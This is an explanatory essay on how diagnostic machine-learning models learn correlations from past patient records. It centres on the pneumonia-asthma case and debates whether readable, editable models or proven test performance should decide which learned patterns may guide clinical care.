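# Machine-Learning Diagnosis and Clinical Oversight: Who Decides Which Correlations Count as Helpful in Medicine

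## How a diagnostic model learns from correlations, and what people decide for it

A diagnostic model is software that has learned from past cases to estimate whether a patient has, or will develop, a condition. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) lists models that read chest X-rays and mammograms, detect abnormal heart rhythms and predict kidney injury in hospital patients. The makers of such a model supply earlier patients' records and outcomes, and a computer searches the records for patterns that predict the outcome, without anyone writing medical rules into the model. These patterns are correlations, meaning that two things occur together more or less often than chance would produce, for whatever reason. Some come from the disease itself, others from how doctors treated earlier patients or how a hospital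 kept its records, and any of them can improve a prediction. Someone has to judge which correlations should guide the care of the next patient, and there is no agreement on who should decide or what evidence they should demand.

Much of the argument goes back to a 1990s project in which researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Home treatment is far cheaper and, for people with mild illness, more comfortable. But about one in nine hospital patients in the project's first dataset died, so a wrong prediction could be fatal.

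### From past cases to a prediction

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of building such a model, using the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. The inputs were 46 facts about each patient, including age, temperature, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma. The label, the recorded answer a model learns to predict, was whether the patient died in hospital. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 records and kept the other 4,352 for testing.

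A model is trained by reducing a penalty for its errors. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), a later study of the same disease, describes the standard procedure for a neural network, a type of model that passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums. The researchers coded a bad outcome as 1 and its absence as 0, and squared the difference between the prediction and the code to get the penalty. A prediction of 0.2 therefore gives a penalty of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 if the patient had a bad outcome, but only 0.04 if the patient did well. The computer adds up these penalties, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats. Each network had 15,104 weights. With enough cases, the predictions approach true probabilities, even though the training records code each outcome only as 0 or 1.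 If there are too few cases, the network begins to fit details peculiar to the patients it was trained on, so the researchers held back a quarter of the training records and stopped training when performance on those began to worsen.

The search can use any correlation that lowers the penalty. Suppose that 20 of 200 patients died. A model without inputs does best by predicting a 0.10 risk of death for every patient, for a total penalty of 18. Then add one input that divides the patients into two groups of 100, with 5 deaths in the first and 15 in the second. Predicting 0.05 for the first group and 0.15 for the second lowers the penalty to 17.5. The reduction is the same whether the input is a blood test, a treatment that half the patients received or the make of the X-ray machine.

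### What people choose before and after training

The label and the penalty together make up the optimisation target, the quantity that training improves. People choose both.

In the 1997 study, "alive" covered everyone who left the hospital alive and everyone still alive in the hospital after 60 days, so a patient who went home and died the following week counted as a survivor. By 2005 the group considered death too narrow a label and replaced it with "dire outcome", which included death within 30 days, severe complications, and admission to intensive care for failing lungs, cardiac arrest or shock. Of the 79 test patients with a dire outcome, 45 did not die, and a model trained on deaths alone would have treated those 45 as successes. Many labels are proxies that developers use because they are easier to measure than what people care about. For example, developers may use a patient's health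 costs to represent how ill the patient is.

People also chose the inputs. The hospital database held more than 250 findings per patient, and clinical experts picked the 46 they knew or suspected were linked with death. For each finding, the database kept the most abnormal value from the first 48 hours in hospital, which differs somewhat from the information a doctor has in the emergency department. It also recorded both normal and missing results as zero.

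The choice of patients mattered most for what came later. The researchers left out people with HIV and people who had been in hospital during the previous week, because their pneumonia differs or their admission was not new. More importantly, the database covered only patients whom doctors had admitted. To draw conclusions about home treatment, Cooper and colleagues (1997) had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption and explained that the ideal test, a trial that sent severely ill people home at random, would be unethical.

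People also decide how much weight to give each kind of error. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues applied a program that learns if–then rules to the same records. They varied how much more heavily to count an error when a patient rated low risk died than when a patient rated high risk survived. The results on the 4,352 test patients, of whom 451 died, were as follows.

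| Weight of a missed death against a false warning | Patients called low risk | Deaths among them | Share of all predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 4,305 | 422 | 89.9% |
| 10 to 1 | 2,926 | 88 | 73.6% |
| 30 to 1 | 1,521 | 15 | 44.6% |
| 80 to 1 | 287 | 1 | 16.9% |

With equal weights, the rules were right about 90% of the time but nearly useless, because they called almost everybody low risk. Predicting survival for every patient would have been right 89.6% of the time. The clinicians on the project wanted no more than about 1% of the "low risk" group to die, which pointed to the 30-to-1 version, even though it was wrong on more than half of all patients. They based that limit on their judgement of acceptable risk, which more pneumonia data could not have supplied.

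### How people measure accuracy

Because the share of correct predictions can be badly misleading, researchers report other measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. If 1% of 10,000 people are ill and sensitivity is 90%, the test flags 90 of the 100 ill people and misses 10. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. If that is also 90%, the test clears 8,910 of the 9,900 healthy people and raises false alarms for the other 990. Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. That share depends heavily on how common the disease is. If 10% of the 10,000 people were ill, the same test would produce 900 true alarms and 900 false ones.

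The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks people. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, the AUC is 0.90 if the alarm is the only score and ties count as half, even though eleven out of twelve alarms are wrong.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. If the software shows "90% risk" beside every alarm but only about 8% of those people are ill, it is badly calibrated. If it showed 8.3% beside each alarm and 0.1% beside everyone else, its calibration would be good, but its AUC would be the same because the order of the patients has not changed. In the pneumonia work, the best network of Cooper and colleagues (2005) learned to put patients in order of risk instead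 of predicting the risk itself. This can produce a good AUC, but it does not by itself give doctors a number they can read as a probability.

Most models produce a score on a scale, and somebody must set the threshold, the predicted risk above which a model raises an alarm or a clinician acts. A lower threshold catches more sick people but also raises more false alarms among healthy ones. In the 2005 study, co-author Michael Fine, whose clinical research included pneumonia, judged that thresholds between 1% and 5% were relevant to deciding where to treat a patient. Other purposes call for different thresholds. *Positive and unlabeled learning from hospital administrative data*, a study of software that finds cases of sepsis missing from hospital billing codes, suggests that regulators correcting the codes might act only on the top 5% or 10% of predictions, because they would worry more about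 wrong corrections than about missed cases. The same threshold can also perform differently in different groups of patients. Kelly and colleagues cite a chest X-ray model whose specificity, at one fixed threshold, ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five sets of patients. Among the 9,900 healthy people in the example, that range would mean anywhere from zero to about 4,300 false alarms.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

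A rule-learning system in the pneumonia project produced the project's best-known result, the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The result reached a wide audience two decades later, when *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) described it. Rich Caruana had trained the project's neural networks as a graduate student.

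The rule accurately described the records. Doctors regarded pneumonia as very dangerous in patients with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) noted in a lecture that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The 2015 paper doesn't report how many went to intensive care, so this explanation comes from people who knew the project and not from measurement, though it is hard to think of a better one. Using the rule to decide admissions would have been dangerous, because it would have marked these patients as safe to send home without the care that had kept them alive.

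The network was more accurate than the rules, but nobody could read what it had learned. The team was certain that it had also picked up the asthma pattern, since a less accurate method had found it. They knew they could try removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they decided against the network because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody would notice. For instance, if pregnant women also received unusually vigorous treatment, the network might recommend sending them home. The team therefore did not use the network on patients and chose logistic regression, an older statistical method that adds up one weighted term per input. The regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single visible weight that the researchers could set to zero or reverse.

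How much accuracy they gave up depends on the dataset. Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, but a difference of only about 0.02 on the other, which covered 14,199 hospital patients. The wider gap calls for some caution because logistic regression did worse with more training data. In the underlying figures, from Cooper and colleagues (2005), it scored 0.828 after training on 1,200 patients but 0.774 with 1,601, and the researchers thought their method of selecting variables might explain the fall. The network scored 0.863 with 1,601 patients. The readable rules scored 0.851, and the difference between them and the network was not statistically significant.

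In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the larger dataset with a newer kind of model, which adds up a separate curve for each input and for a few pairs of inputs, so a person can inspect each one. It reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, which the original project had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained these two patterns as well, and recommended checking before anyone removed or edited those terms.

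Later papers on the case locate the fault in different places. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) points out that the death records were probably accurate, but whether a patient dies depends on the treatment as well as the illness, and the label mixed the two. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) says such a model estimates risk "under current care", meaning the risk given whatever treatment similar patients used to receive. A doctor deciding on admission needs to know instead the risk if this patient goes home. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) also criticises the repair. It argues that the 2015 researchers corrected the asthma weight by hand when the real problem was that the model estimated something other than what its users needed to know.

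This criticism is largely right. Setting the asthma weight to zero removes an obvious danger, but the new value comes from the editor's medical knowledge, because the records contain no patients with asthma who stayed at home. Caruana said something similar in Sylvia's interview *Opening the “Black Box”*, where he explained that a model cannot learn what would happen without the usual protocol if every patient receives it. Editing the weight is still better than leaving it alone, but it requires a model that people can read.

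In his slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana also calls the uncorrected model correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment. An insurer wants to know how many of its pneumonia patients will die given the care they will get, and patients with asthma will continue to get intensive care. The same weights would cause deaths if a hospital used them to decide whom to admit. The intended use, which is the maker's statement of what a device does and for which patients and users, is therefore one of the choices that shape a model, even though it doesn't change the software.

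### Three kinds of correlation

The pneumonia records contain three kinds of correlations. All three lower the training penalty in the same way, but they behave differently when circumstances change.

Some predictors are signs of the disease or its severity. In the 2015 model, predicted risk rose steeply with fast breathing, very high fever and high levels of urea nitrogen in the blood, which can indicate kidney damage, heart failure or internal bleeding. Doctors would expect these signs to matter at another hospital or in another decade because they reflect the patient's physical condition.

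Asthma belongs to a different group, predictors that reflect past care. The lower risk that the model assigned to patients without a recorded urea nitrogen result probably belongs there too. Doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well, so a missing result reflects the doctor's impression of the patient. Such predictors are reliable as long as doctors go on acting as they did. A model that influences treatment can change how doctors act and so make its own predictions unreliable, a problem that *The risks of risk assessment* calls the prediction paradox. If hospitals had sent patients with asthma home on the model's advice, the low death rate on which that advice was based would have disappeared.

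The remaining correlations are accidents of how people collected the data. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero, because the database entered zero when a rate was normal or nobody had recorded it, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A model trained on these records associates zero with lower risk, but that association would not hold in a hospital whose software enters zero when a sensor comes loose. Medical images contain similar accidents, such as the ruler that dermatologists often place beside a suspicious mole. Researchers call a cue a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, and stops predicting the label when circumstances change.

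Sorting a correlation into one of these groups takes knowledge from outside the data, and sometimes even experts cannot do it. The 2015 model showed small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues thought that the first jump might reflect retirement and a change in health insurance, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but they could not rule out that the later jump was a quirk of the model. Deleting a doubtful input may not remove the pattern, because related inputs may also carry it. Wheezing, for example, was another of the 46 inputs, so a model trained without asthma could have learned some of the same pattern from wheezing. In his slides, Caruana advises leaving suspect inputs in during training, looking at what the model has learned from them, and editing the model afterwards.

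### Who should judge

People hold six main views on who or what should decide which correlations may guide care, and most real systems combine several. One is that a correlation must make medical sense before anyone relies on it. A second is that any pattern is acceptable, explained or not, if the model has performed well in proper tests. Some people would leave the decision to the treating clinician, who can weigh a model's output against everything else about the patient. Others would leave it to regulators, who can require evidence for a stated intended use before a company sells the device. A fifth view is that each hospital must test a tool on its own patients and equipment, however well it performed elsewhere. The last is that patients and the public should help choose the target, because choosing what to predict and which errors to avoid means choosing whose interests come first.

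## The view that a correlation must make medical sense

On this view, a model is safe only after people with medical knowledge have read what it has learned and removed whatever would mislead a doctor, however well it does on test patients. In a 2017 keynote, Caruana described an imaginary model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients and thousands of excellent clinical inputs. He said it would still be unsafe to use on real patients unless an expert could understand and edit it. He told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model ever trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are statistically true but wrong for the intended use. That figure comes from his experience, not a survey, and it would be hard to check for models that people cannot read.

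The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes a similarly strict view. Several doctors and philosophers argue instead that readability is a strong advantage but not always a requirement.

### How an additive model works

Caruana's preferred method is the generalised additive model, the kind that he and his colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records in 2015. It has one curve for each input. To make a prediction, the computer reads one number off each curve for the patient in question and adds the numbers together. With a few extra terms for pairs of inputs, the formula is:

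g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The outcome y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death. Each xⱼ is one fact about the patient, such as age, and fⱼ is the curve for that fact. Each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of facts, and β₀ is a baseline that all patients share. The function g converts a probability p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because the sum of these terms can take any value, while a probability must be between 0 and 1.

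In the pneumonia data, the baseline is about −2.2, or a 10% risk of death. For a patient of 86, the age curve adds about 0.35, which gives −1.85, or a 14% risk. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 more, which raises the total to at least −0.85 and the risk to at least 30%. For a patient under 50, the age curve instead subtracts about 0.27.

Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In this model, the computer learns the shapes from the data, and they can bend or jump. Caruana and colleagues fitted the model to 100 random resamples of the records and drew error bars from the variation. They kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of variables, which brought the total to 56 graphs. The graph for age and cancer, for example, showed the highest risk in the youngest cancer patients, probably because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. Because the model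 adds the terms together and each averages zero across the training patients, an editor can redraw or delete one graph without changing the others.

### Who edited the curves, and on what grounds

In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) added heart disease to the list of conditions that seemed to protect pneumonia patients, which already included asthma, chest pain and chronic lung disease. Caruana said that what the model had learned about these conditions might need editing.

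*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAM Changer, a program for editing additive models on screen. The user selects part of a curve and flattens it, draws a straight line across it or forces it to rise steadily. The program recalculates accuracy, shows which kinds of patients the change affects and keeps a log in which editors can record their reasons. One physician and three researchers discussed the pneumonia model on a video call while one of the researchers edited it. In another session, the physician edited a model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, built from the records of 26,564 children. The model was trained to predict whether a child had received sepsis treatment, so it had learned from doctors' past decisions.

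| Pattern in the model | Change | Ground for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia: asthma lowers risk | Deleted the term, which gives these patients average risk | Earlier and more intensive care may explain the pattern |
| Pneumonia: risk jumps between ages 86 and 87 | Drew a straight line from 81 to 87 | Patients aged 81 to 86 might miss care they need |
| Pneumonia: risk drops after age 100 | Kept risk at the level of slightly younger patients | No robust evidence that the drop is real, and a duty to do no harm |
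| Sepsis: risk peaks at 96°F (35.6°C) | Removed the peak | No physiological reason for it |
| Sepsis: risk dips at 103–104°F (39.4–40°C) | Flattened the dip | Doctors may have delayed treatment while they watched the child's response to fever medicine |
| Sepsis: risk falls at very low blood pressure | Raised the risk | A false alarm is safer than a missed case |

Some of these grounds are guesses about how doctors treated earlier patients, and others rest on physiology. The blood pressure change was mainly a choice between errors, because the physician thought most of the extreme readings were mistakes but still preferred the model to raise an alarm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they would edit differently for prostate cancer screening, where they consider false alarms the greater danger. So "medical sense" here includes a judgement about harm as well as knowledge of the body.

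The jumps at particular ages are harder to judge. Caruana and colleagues had suggested checking whether the rise at 86 appeared in other samples of patients, but Wang and colleagues smoothed it without reporting such a check. Some outside evidence supports the idea that doctors treat people differently once they pass a certain age. Advisory Board (2020) described a study led by Anupam Jena of Harvard, which found that bypass surgery rates differed between patients aged 79 and 80, with no similar difference at neighbouring ages. The 80-year-olds also died at a higher rate. The researchers cautioned that this did not prove cause. The pneumonia jumps, at 67 and 86, also do not fall exactly on round numbers.

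In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) built a readable model and found sudden jumps in the risk of death, as well as places where risk runs opposite to what the illness itself would cause. Risk can run the opposite way if doctors begin treatment when a measurement reaches a round number, so that patients just past it do better than slightly healthier patients who have not reached it. Such anomalies have persisted despite advances in medicine. If doctors' habits cause them, smoothing the curve corrects the model but doesn't change how patients are treated, so doctors should also be told about them.

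### Finding errors that accuracy tests miss

The main argument for readability is that an ordinary accuracy test cannot find errors like the asthma pattern. Test patients from the same hospitals received the same kind of care, so the model scores well by using the very pattern that makes it dangerous. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, illustrate this with a well-known experiment in which a model scored well at telling wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background of the wolf pictures. They add that a developer who can see such a fault can correct it cheaply on a computer, whereas drug developers have no equally quick way to revise a product.

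Rudin argues that people should build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Explanation programs such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input contributed to a single prediction. *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records* describes a planned hospital tool that would explain its predictions this way. For a patient flagged as likely to fall, it would list factors such as age 85, recent surgery and sedatives as raising the risk, and independent mobility as lowering it.

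A list like this is easy to read, but it only approximates what the model computed. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, point out that users may not know how faithful the approximation is. An approximation that matched the model for every possible patient would itself be a readable model, making the opaque one unnecessary. They also distinguish explaining a result from justifying it. Highlighting the part of a breast scan that led to a "high risk" result explains the result, but gives a doctor who disagrees little reason to accept it.

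Explanations of single cases can still expose glaring faults. Heat maps, for example, colour the parts of an image that influenced a result. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, accepts that they are useful for finding such faults, though they do not show how the model works as a whole. An additive model's curve, by contrast, applies to every patient, including patients the developers never thought to check.

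Language models present the same difficulty in a new form. They can give fluent medical reasons for their answers, but those reasons are also model output and may not describe how the model reached the answer. *Instability Floors* (2026) reports a more basic problem with the answers themselves. In a small pilot with four patient cases, each in six versions, clinical language-model agents changed their answer in 5 of 24 comparisons between character-for-character identical descriptions. A doctor who approves of the reasons for one answer therefore cannot assume that the model will follow them when given the same case again. An additive model, by contrast, always gives the same result for the same inputs.

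### Answering to patients and courts

Yoon and colleagues also argue that a model's readability affects who is to blame for its mistakes. They imagine a well-tested model that mistakes COVID-19 for a cold, so that a patient who needs a ventilator goes home. If the doctor fully understood the model's faulty reasoning and followed it anyway, the doctor bears much of the blame. If nobody could have seen the fault, more of the blame falls on the model's developers and testers.

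Yoon and colleagues also cite an American case in which a doctor prescribed two weight-loss drugs that a decision program had recommended. The patient should not have taken them, and she died. A lower court ruled for the doctor and the software company, partly because it thought the medical expert knew too little about programming, but the patient's side won on appeal in 2018. Yoon and colleagues argue that secrecy about how such a program works makes a case like this harder to investigate, whether or not the program uses machine learning.

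This argument supports access for investigators more clearly than it supports readable models at the bedside. Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that many end users never want to look at the model and prefer a red, yellow or green light. A doctor who sees only the light is in much the same position as a doctor using an opaque model, even if a colleague inspected every curve before installation. A readable model could even expose that doctor to more blame, because the reasons were available.

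The argument from patients' rights is even weaker. Yoon and colleagues think patients and doctors may never trust recommendations they cannot understand, but concede that patients usually want to know why a doctor recommends a treatment, not how it works. Grote thinks asking patients to interpret a model's explanations burdens them too much, and would have the clinician or a consent form describe how the model works.

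### Better care from a less accurate model

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that a readable model may help patients more than an opaque one, even if the readable model is less accurate. The philosopher Alex John London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", and they reply that a blanket preference for accuracy may be one too.

Their reasoning starts from how clinicians respond to software. A model helps only if someone acts on its output, and people often reject good advice from a program, especially if they are experts in the field, have seen the program make even a small mistake, or cannot see how it works. Suppose an opaque model is right about 95 patients in 100 and a readable one about 92. If doctors follow the opaque model half the time and the readable one nearly always, the readable one could do more good. Accuracy may also matter less for some tasks.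 In one study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then judge themselves.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that a less accurate, readable model could lead to better care. Hatherley and colleagues cite no trial in which one did, and they do not oppose opaque models in general. Their argument also depends on people understanding the model, which readability does not guarantee. Grote cites research in which people struggled to spot faults even in quite simple readable models because they had too much information to take in.

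### The cost in accuracy

For tables of data, such as ages, blood tests and diagnoses, readable models seem to lose very little accuracy. On the pneumonia records, random forests and LogitBoost, two less readable methods that combine many decision trees, had AUCs of 0.846 and 0.849, slightly below the additive model's 0.857. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs and 195,901 training patients. The additive model scored 0.7833 and LogitBoost 0.7835.

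Rudin considers the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for tabular data. She adds that developers who can see what a model has learned can clean up the data and build a better model. Her rule, which seems reasonable for tabular data, is that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision without first showing that no readable model can match it.

The readmission model, however, had more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues did not try to present them all. They examined the six largest terms for each of three patients. Anyone could read any given curve, but a pattern like the asthma one could easily go unnoticed among the thousands that nobody had examined.

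Images are harder because a single pixel in an X-ray has no medical meaning, so a doctor would learn nothing from a curve for each pixel. Grote therefore distinguishes strong readability, where the whole model is simple enough to follow, from a moderate form that adds readable parts to a deep neural network. He doubts that the simple models can replace deep networks where deep networks perform extremely well.

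Grote's main example of the moderate form is a 2021 mammography model by Alina Jade Barnett, Rudin and colleagues. Radiologists marked the edges of lumps on some of the training images, and training penalised the network for relying on irrelevant parts of the image. For a new image, the model highlights a region, compares it with typical examples it has learned and estimates the chance of cancer. Radiologists achieved an AUC of 0.91, and the model scored about seven points lower. Grote notes that it is unclear how an unrestricted network would have done, so we don't know how much accuracy, if any, was lost by making the model readable. It is also unclear whether the design reduces doctors' errors. He would still choose a model whose workings are reasonably well known over one that usually performs very well but can fail badly, and says this preference may ultimately be a value judgement.

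### When the expert is wrong

Because medical knowledge has gaps, a rule that every pattern must make sense could discard a true discovery. Grote observes that many diseases have no known biological marker, and that a doctor may be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar pattern is an accident of the data or something people have missed. The lower risk after age 100 is a small example. Caruana and colleagues suspected that it came from having too few very old patients, but they and Wang's group also mentioned that people who live that long may have unusual genes. The edit removed the pattern before anyone had found out what caused it.

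Experts can also accept a pattern too readily. In the sepsis model, risk was lowest at a breathing rate about five breaths a minute below the supposed normal. Wang and colleagues found this reasonable because healthy adults breathe more slowly than the textbook range suggests, even though the patients were children. The explanation may hold for children too, but the example shows how easily people find a reason for a curve that looks roughly right.

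Some errors produce curves that look right. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2024) discusses the coma scale, on which 3 means completely unresponsive and 15 fully responsive. Staff who cannot assess a heavily sedated patient should record this, but some enter 3 or 15 instead. A curve showing high risk at 3 would make sense to any doctor, although some of the patients scored 3 were not in a coma. Finding the error takes someone who knows how the staff fill in the form.

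A sensible reply is to treat an implausible pattern as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of error. Grote suggests using complex models to discover possible relationships, testing those relationships, and then building a simpler model for use with patients. The sepsis team similarly held back from drawing a straight line through a flat stretch of the breathing curve, because common lung conditions such as bronchiolitis can make a child breathe faster without sepsis, and the line might have hidden this effect.

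Investigation matters because an expert who edits a model without evidence about cause can replace an error in the data with their own. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves show correlations, and that some curves would change if the model were retrained with inputs added or removed. Wang and colleagues call their asthma edit a step in the right direction but say further experiments are needed, since asthma patients' true risk may be above average.

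The usual accuracy test cannot show whether an edit is right either. The test patients with asthma also received intensive care, so a correct edit would probably make the model score slightly worse. Levelling the curve after age 100 turned two correct predictions into false alarms in a sample of 5,000, which does not show whether the change was wise.

Editors also disagree with one another. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a loan-repayment model in which applicants with almost no debt scored worse than those with a little more. Five said the pattern made sense, since such applicants may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one because they thought people should not score worse for having no debt. Another participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

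Defenders of editing reply that leaving a curve alone is also a decision, and that an opaque model contains the same errors where nobody can dispute them. GAM Changer makes users review every change before saving, and anyone can later reverse one. The physician who edited the sepsis model feared that a child might die because the child's temperature fell into one of the unexplained dips and so raised no alarm. That fear justifies filling in a dip, even though doing so causes some false alarms, but it does not justify removing the peak at 96°F. Removing the peak lowered the predicted risk for some children, and the only grounds were that nobody could think of a physiological reason for the peak. An edit that lowers a patient's predicted risk needs stronger evidence than that. Wang and colleagues planned to monitor the edited model over time in a large hospital.

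## The view that proven performance is enough

People who hold the second view think a hospital may rely on a pattern that nobody can explain, as long as careful tests show that the model beats the alternatives for a stated purpose. They would have tested the sepsis model with and without its peak at 96°F and kept the version that did better for patients. The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for this view in 2019.

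### London's argument

London argues that engineers can justify each part of a bridge from known facts about loads and materials only because they understand the causes at work almost completely. Many people think a doctor, or a program advising a doctor, should be able to give the same kind of justification, but medicine's knowledge of causes is still patchy, even though it is one of the oldest practical sciences. Aristotle noticed that people with experience and no theory sometimes get better results than people with theory alone.

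Doctors often use treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that patients got better justified the use of both drugs.

Treatments based on plausible explanations have done a good deal of harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from coming back, but a series of clinical trials showed they were wrong. A similar mistake led doctors to give women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow transplants. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped the treatment early because more of them were developing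 cancer and dying than in the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although somebody had a reason to expect each of them to work. If medical plausibility is such a poor guide to which drugs work, London sees little reason to trust it as a filter for correlations.

Doctors' judgement is also hard to inspect. Patients in a clinic often differ from the people who took part in trials, so doctors adjust for age, other illnesses and other factors, relying partly on experience. They may be unable to say exactly what they based a decision on, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. Researchers can at least run a program on thousands of cases and count its mistakes. If a hospital picks a less accurate program because people can understand how it works, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests.

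London and Caruana agree that the pneumonia model was right about risk under usual care, but they draw different lessons from the asthma case. London thinks the mistake would have been to use the model for a decision on which nobody had tested it. Being able to read a model can even encourage this mistake. In one model of hospital readmissions, a negative cocaine test predicted a higher chance of return. A reader might invent an explanation and act on it, but nobody can tell from the pattern how to keep patients out of hospital. London would restrict each model to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as regulators approve drugs for particular conditions.

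Ordinary accuracy tests miss the asthma pattern. Even a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions for current patients but staff cannot see them, would have missed it, because patients with asthma would still have gone to intensive care. The fault would have appeared only once the model began to influence admissions, and by then some patients might have died. Reading the model's rules exposed the fault without putting anyone at risk. London suggests that with fuller treatment records, even a simple model would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. However, Caruana noted that no model can learn this if every patient with asthma receives intensive care.

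### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. They defend a view they call computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that usually gives trustworthy results, even if nobody can follow the process. For example, if a program that calculates chemotherapy doses has proved reliable, staff have good reason to believe its dose is right.

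Durán and Jongsma take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. The first is verification and validation, in which developers compare the program's results with known solutions and experimental data. The second is robustness analysis, which checks that a result does not depend on an arbitrary feature of the model. The third is a record of past successes and failures, and the fourth is the judgement of experts. Durán and Jongsma put most weight on experts, partly because reliability varies from place to place. They mention Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between a New York cancer centre and a hospital in Copenhagen.

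They also argue that explanations cannot give doctors a reason to trust a program's diagnosis. Suppose a second program produces a heat map to show why the first one called a mole cancerous. The doctor now needs a reason to believe the heat map, and the second program may be just as hard to follow as the first. This is a fair objection to explanation programs, but it is much weaker against an additive model, which needs no second program to explain it.

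*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out that Durán and Jongsma say in one place that reliabilism does not require transparency and in another that transparency is necessary. Grote finds the four signs too vague to apply, since nobody has worked out what each would require of a medical model or how accurate a model must be to be trustworthy. The formal definition is even weaker, because it calls a process reliable if its next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable process that was right by luck. A program that was right 55% of the time could count as reliable if its predecessor was right 50% of the time.

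Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, answered that they never meant the list to be complete and that other signs could be added, such as a measure of the uncertainty in each result. They also repeated that reliabilism is an alternative to transparency and does not require anyone to examine the algorithm's inner workings. Their reply clears up the contradiction but gives no figure for how reliable a program must be.

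Durán and Jongsma do not think that a reliable result settles what a doctor should do. They imagine a program that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Doctors who believe the prediction could still disagree about the safest response. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. So even on this view, proven performance is enough only for believing a model's output, and acting on it takes a further judgement about harms and benefits.

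Véliz and colleagues add that in some programs, part of that judgement is hidden. A recommendation of chemotherapy may depend on a trade-off between pain and length of life, and if nobody can inspect the program, the patient cannot tell how the trade-off was made. Durán and Jongsma suggest that the program rank several suitable treatments, so that doctor and patient can discuss them. This helps, but the ranking still depends on a choice about what to count.

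### How far the comparison with drugs holds

London's argument depends on trial results holding up in ordinary use. People often assume this for drugs, provided that the trial included the relevant kinds of patient. Grote argues that they cannot assume it for a model, which may fail in another hospital in the same city. A tablet contains the same chemical everywhere, but a model's inputs depend on cameras, laboratory machines and the way staff fill in forms. Grote cites a program for detecting eye disease caused by diabetes, which had outperformed specialist doctors during its development. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because of poor lighting.

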